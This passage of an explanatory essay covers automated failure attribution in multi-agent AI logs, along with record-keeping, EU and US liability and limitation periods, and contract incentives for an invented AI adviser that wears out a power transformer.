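AI agents can leave a complete record of every message and action, which removes the main difficulty the bromide doctors faced. But the log of a failed task may run to a hundred steps or more, and somebody has to find the step that caused the failure. *Automated failure attribution* means using a model to find that step.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual starting point, a benchmark called Who&When. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each log, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A model has to find both. The best method in the study named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

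The models often detected that something had gone wrong but did not find where it began. In a long log, an early misunderstanding may cause a dozen visible mistakes later.

Later methods improved by using the definition of a decisive error more directly. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer why a step went wrong, propose the smallest correction, and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. This raised accuracy at finding the decisive step from 16.7% to 47.5% on logs from automatically designed systems, and from 12.1% to 29.3% on the more complex logs from systems that people had designed. The models in these studies are now well out of date, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current models.

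West and colleagues' method relies on an imagined corrected run. *AgenTracer* (2025) instead describes a system that replaces a suspect step and reruns the rest of the task. Its developers also inserted errors into successful runs to create failures with known causes, and trained a small model on both kinds of example. This model identified the responsible agents and steps more accurately than much larger general-purpose models.

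A single successful rerun proves little, because agents behave somewhat randomly. If a corrected step leads to success in eight of ten reruns, but the unchanged step also succeeds in three of ten, the correction accounts for only about five of the eight successes. Investigators therefore need to rerun both versions several times, from the same starting point and with the same tools. This is possible for a coding task, but much harder if the agent has sent an email or changed a live website.

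The definition of a decisive error also assumes that correcting a single step would have prevented the failure. That may not be true of any of the 720 hot evenings. Removing any one of them would have saved about 0.01% of the life of upgraded paper, and the transformer would still have failed in the same short circuit. A search for the earliest decisive step would then find no error in the adviser's record, so the investigator has to rerun all six winters without the whole routine.

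## Keeping records and assigning responsibility over long delays

An investigator can rerun six winters without the hot evenings only if someone kept the records of those winters. By the time the transformer fails, the operators may have retired and the company that sold the adviser may have closed. When the utility starts taking the advice, it therefore has to decide which records to keep.

### What to record each evening

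| What to keep | What it lets an investigator decide |
|---|---|
| The exact recommendation, with any reasons and reassurances | Whether the adviser recommended the harmful action, and whether it gave any warning |
| The model's version, settings and instructions | Which other sites took advice from the same system, and whether the current version would repeat it |
| Everything the adviser received as input | Whether the fault lay in the data or in how the adviser used it |
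| The alternatives it offered, with estimated costs | What the operator could have done instead, and at what price |
| What the operator did, and when | How much of the damage came from following the advice |
| The transformer's condition before and after | How much wear occurred, and how much was there already |

Exact wording matters because a summary can leave out the part in dispute, such as whether ChatGPT had suggested bromide as food.

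The operator's actions can change how much of the damage should be attributed to the adviser. If the adviser recommends running the invented transformer at 150% of its rated current for four hours and the operator leaves the load on for seven, the first four hours use about 19 equivalent hours of insulation life. The other three use about 63, because the oil is hot by then. An investigator who had only the recommendation and a sample of the transformer's insulating paper might blame the adviser for all 82.

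A product name doesn't identify the model, since a developer can change the model and keep the name. To rerun an old question on the model that first answered it, the investigator also needs a working copy of that model. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the utility won't have a copy unless its contract requires the vendor to keep one or leave one with a third party.

It also helps to record what the adviser could have seen but didn't. At North Hyde, the moisture reading sat in the company's computer system for years. An adviser that never received such a reading has a different fault from one that received it and still recommended running the transformer hot for an evening, and the two faults need different remedies.

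The utility should keep the recommendations that operators rejected for later comparison, and file everything under the transformer's serial number in case the unit moves. It should also keep its own copy of the records, because the vendor may later have to defend itself against a claim that depends on them.

Storing records of advice costs little. One recommendation a day for 14 years makes about 5,100 records, which would fit on a memory stick even at 10 megabytes each. Keeping them readable through several changes of software takes more effort.

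### How long the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems. A grid adviser could probably comply without logging the alternatives it offered or the state of the transformer.

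The provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the rule reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that the same minimum applies to the organisation using the system. Both must also choose a period that suits the system's purpose, which is a good argument for keeping a transformer adviser's logs much longer. But six months is the only number in either rule, and a company that wants to delete its logs will cite that figure.

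These duties have not begun. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the duties might not apply to an adviser that only saves money, because the category covers safety components of the electricity supply.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the power grid. Recent versions of TOP-001, its standard for transmission operations, require grid operators to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days, and most other evidence of compliance for the current calendar year and the one before. Auditors can ask for other evidence going back to the previous audit.

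With a hot evening every day, the invented transformer has a thermal life of 14 years.

| Record | Minimum period | Share of 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operator logs and voice recordings (NERC) | 90 days | 2% |
| Automatic logs (AI Act) | Six months | 4% |
| Most other operating evidence (NERC) | One to two years | 7% to 14% |
| Technical documentation (AI Act) | Ten years | 71% |

The ten-year figure, from a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios, covers documents about how the developer built and tested the system, so it wouldn't preserve the adviser's recommendation on a particular night. The other periods suit a regulator checking recent conduct. To judge slow wear, the utility should keep the records until the transformer has left service, an engineer has examined its paper, and the time for legal claims has passed.

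### Who can claim under the EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took reasonable care. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

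Software, including an AI system that customers reach over the internet, now counts as a product under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). However, the directive's introductory notes exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book, and an adviser's output is information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper *Krone* had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. An AI company might also argue that bad advice doesn't make its product defective, but that defence would be harder to sustain because the notes class AI developers as manufacturers and state that software can cause damage by running.

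The utility can't use the directive to recover the cost of its transformer, because compensation is only for natural persons and doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes or financial loss alone. But if the transformer caught fire, a neighbour with burns or a damaged house could claim against the adviser's manufacturer. The operator's approval of the recommendation wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the neighbour, although the neighbour's own carelessness could.

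The neighbour would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once the neighbour has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some of what the neighbour has to prove, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise:

- It presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds that evidence, if the product malfunctioned obviously, or if it broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. Lacking a legally required logging function counts as breaking such a rule.
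- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the neighbour shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. In the earlier example, the advice accounted for 29% of all failures but 67% of those from worn insulation, so the neighbour's case could depend on whether an engineer had identified what broke.

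Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has. A vendor that lawfully deleted its logs after six months may have little to hand over in year nine, and the neighbour would then need the utility's copy.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be weak for an adviser that ignored insulation ageing, which engineers have modelled for decades, but stronger for a harm that science had not yet recognised. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

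Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. Around August, Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Sweden's bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so claimants in late states may have to rely on older national rules for a while.

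The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

### Claims that expire before the failure

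Under the directive, a claimant has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if a personal injury appeared too slowly for them to sue within ten.

If a vendor launches the adviser in January 2027 and a utility follows it every evening, the transformer's thermal life runs out in early 2041, after the ten years end in January 2037. The extension probably wouldn't help a neighbour burned in 2041, because the burns appear at once and the 14-year delay was in the transformer wearing out. It would suit someone whose kidneys failed slowly after years of following a chatbot's advice about supplements.

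An update can restart the ten years only if it changes the product substantially. If the vendor made such a change in 2032, the neighbour could still sue over the new version in 2041, but would have to show that the new version caused the damage. That would be difficult without a record of which version produced which advice.

The utility's own claim would normally be for breach of its contract with the vendor, and the directive leaves contract claims to national law. In England, the usual limit is six years from the breach, or twelve if the contract was signed as a deed. The six years normally start even if nobody could have noticed the breach. If each harmful recommendation counts as a separate breach, the utility could still sue over the last six years of hot evenings, which caused about 43% of the wear. It would also have to show that the advice broke a term of the contract, such as a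 promise to take insulation life into account.

American law on the sale of goods is usually stricter. Most states give buyers four years from delivery to sue, unless the seller explicitly guaranteed future performance. It is often unclear whether software supplied as an online service counts as goods.

Many states also have a *statute of repose*, a final deadline for suing that runs from a fixed event, such as a sale, and can expire before any harm occurs. In Texas, the deadline for most product liability claims, including claims for property damage, is 15 years from the sale. If the manufacturer promised in writing that the product would be safe for longer, the deadline extends to the end of the promised period. Texas also makes an exception for diseases that appear late.

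The next table assumes that the utility bought the adviser at launch and that the transformer failed 14 years later.

| Type of claim | When time starts | Time limit | Is there still a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Launch | 10 years | No |
| EU, slow-appearing injury | Launch | 25 years | Yes, but not for burns in the fire |
| English contract | Each breach | 6 years | For the most recent advice |
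| American sale of goods | Delivery | 4 years | Only with a guarantee of future performance |
| Texas product liability | Sale | 15 years | Yes, for about another year |

The Texas deadline is not the only obstacle there, since American courts have not settled when software is a product.

### Making later results matter to the seller

A utility can set its own terms in the contract. It might hold back part of the vendor's fee until later results arrive (a form of *deferred pay*), or pay in full but keep the right to take money back (a *clawback*). It might also ask for a *warranty*, a promise to pay if the equipment doesn't last. An AI system has no salary, so all three apply to the people who develop it, sell it or decide to use it.

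Some of the best evidence for such contracts comes from aircraft engines. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared engines whose manufacturer charged airlines for each repair with engines whose manufacturer was paid for the time they ran. Reliability was 25% to 40% higher under the second kind of contract. Airlines had chosen their own contracts, so the study had to adjust statistically for differences between airlines. An engine maker also sees results within months and maintains the engines itself, whereas an adviser's vendor may wait years for results and never work on the transformer.

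Incentives weaken when payment is delayed. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked Indian loan officers to assess past loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers who earned bonuses for good loans and lost money on bad ones examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The effect was weaker when the officers had to wait months for the money. A payment due in 14 years may therefore have very little influence.

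A long delay also makes a penalty a weaker deterrent. At an interest rate of 8%, a $1 million penalty due in 14 years is worth about $340,000 today. If the vendor has an even chance of closing before then, its owners may value the penalty at $170,000. The penalty would have to be nearly $6 million to matter as much to them as $1 million today, and a vendor that had closed still wouldn't pay it.

Clawbacks can move the harm somewhere else. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied companies that had chosen to adopt clawbacks for executives' pay. The companies made fewer of the accounting adjustments that might trigger a clawback, but they cut spending on things such as research to reach their profit targets instead, and the total amount of manipulation didn't fall. A vendor that loses money only when insulation fails could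 similarly move the wear to the tap-changer.

A shorter delay helps with most of these problems. The utility could release part of the held-back fee each year if calculated wear stayed within an agreed allowance, and the rest after an engineer had tested the paper. As with the adviser's score, at least one test should be left out of the payment formula. A third party should hold the money so that it remains available if the vendor closes. An insurance policy can serve the same purpose if it covers claims made after the vendor has closed.

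If the utility replaces its adviser, the new vendor may get the blame for damage that an earlier one caused. Inspecting the transformer at each changeover gives both vendors a baseline. If evenings under the first adviser used 30% of the insulation's life and evenings under its successor used 10%, the utility could take three-quarters of the loss from the first vendor's held-back fees and a quarter from the second's, even though the transformer failed under the second. The same applies to the utility's own managers, who may collect a bonus for low winter costs and move on before the transformer fails.
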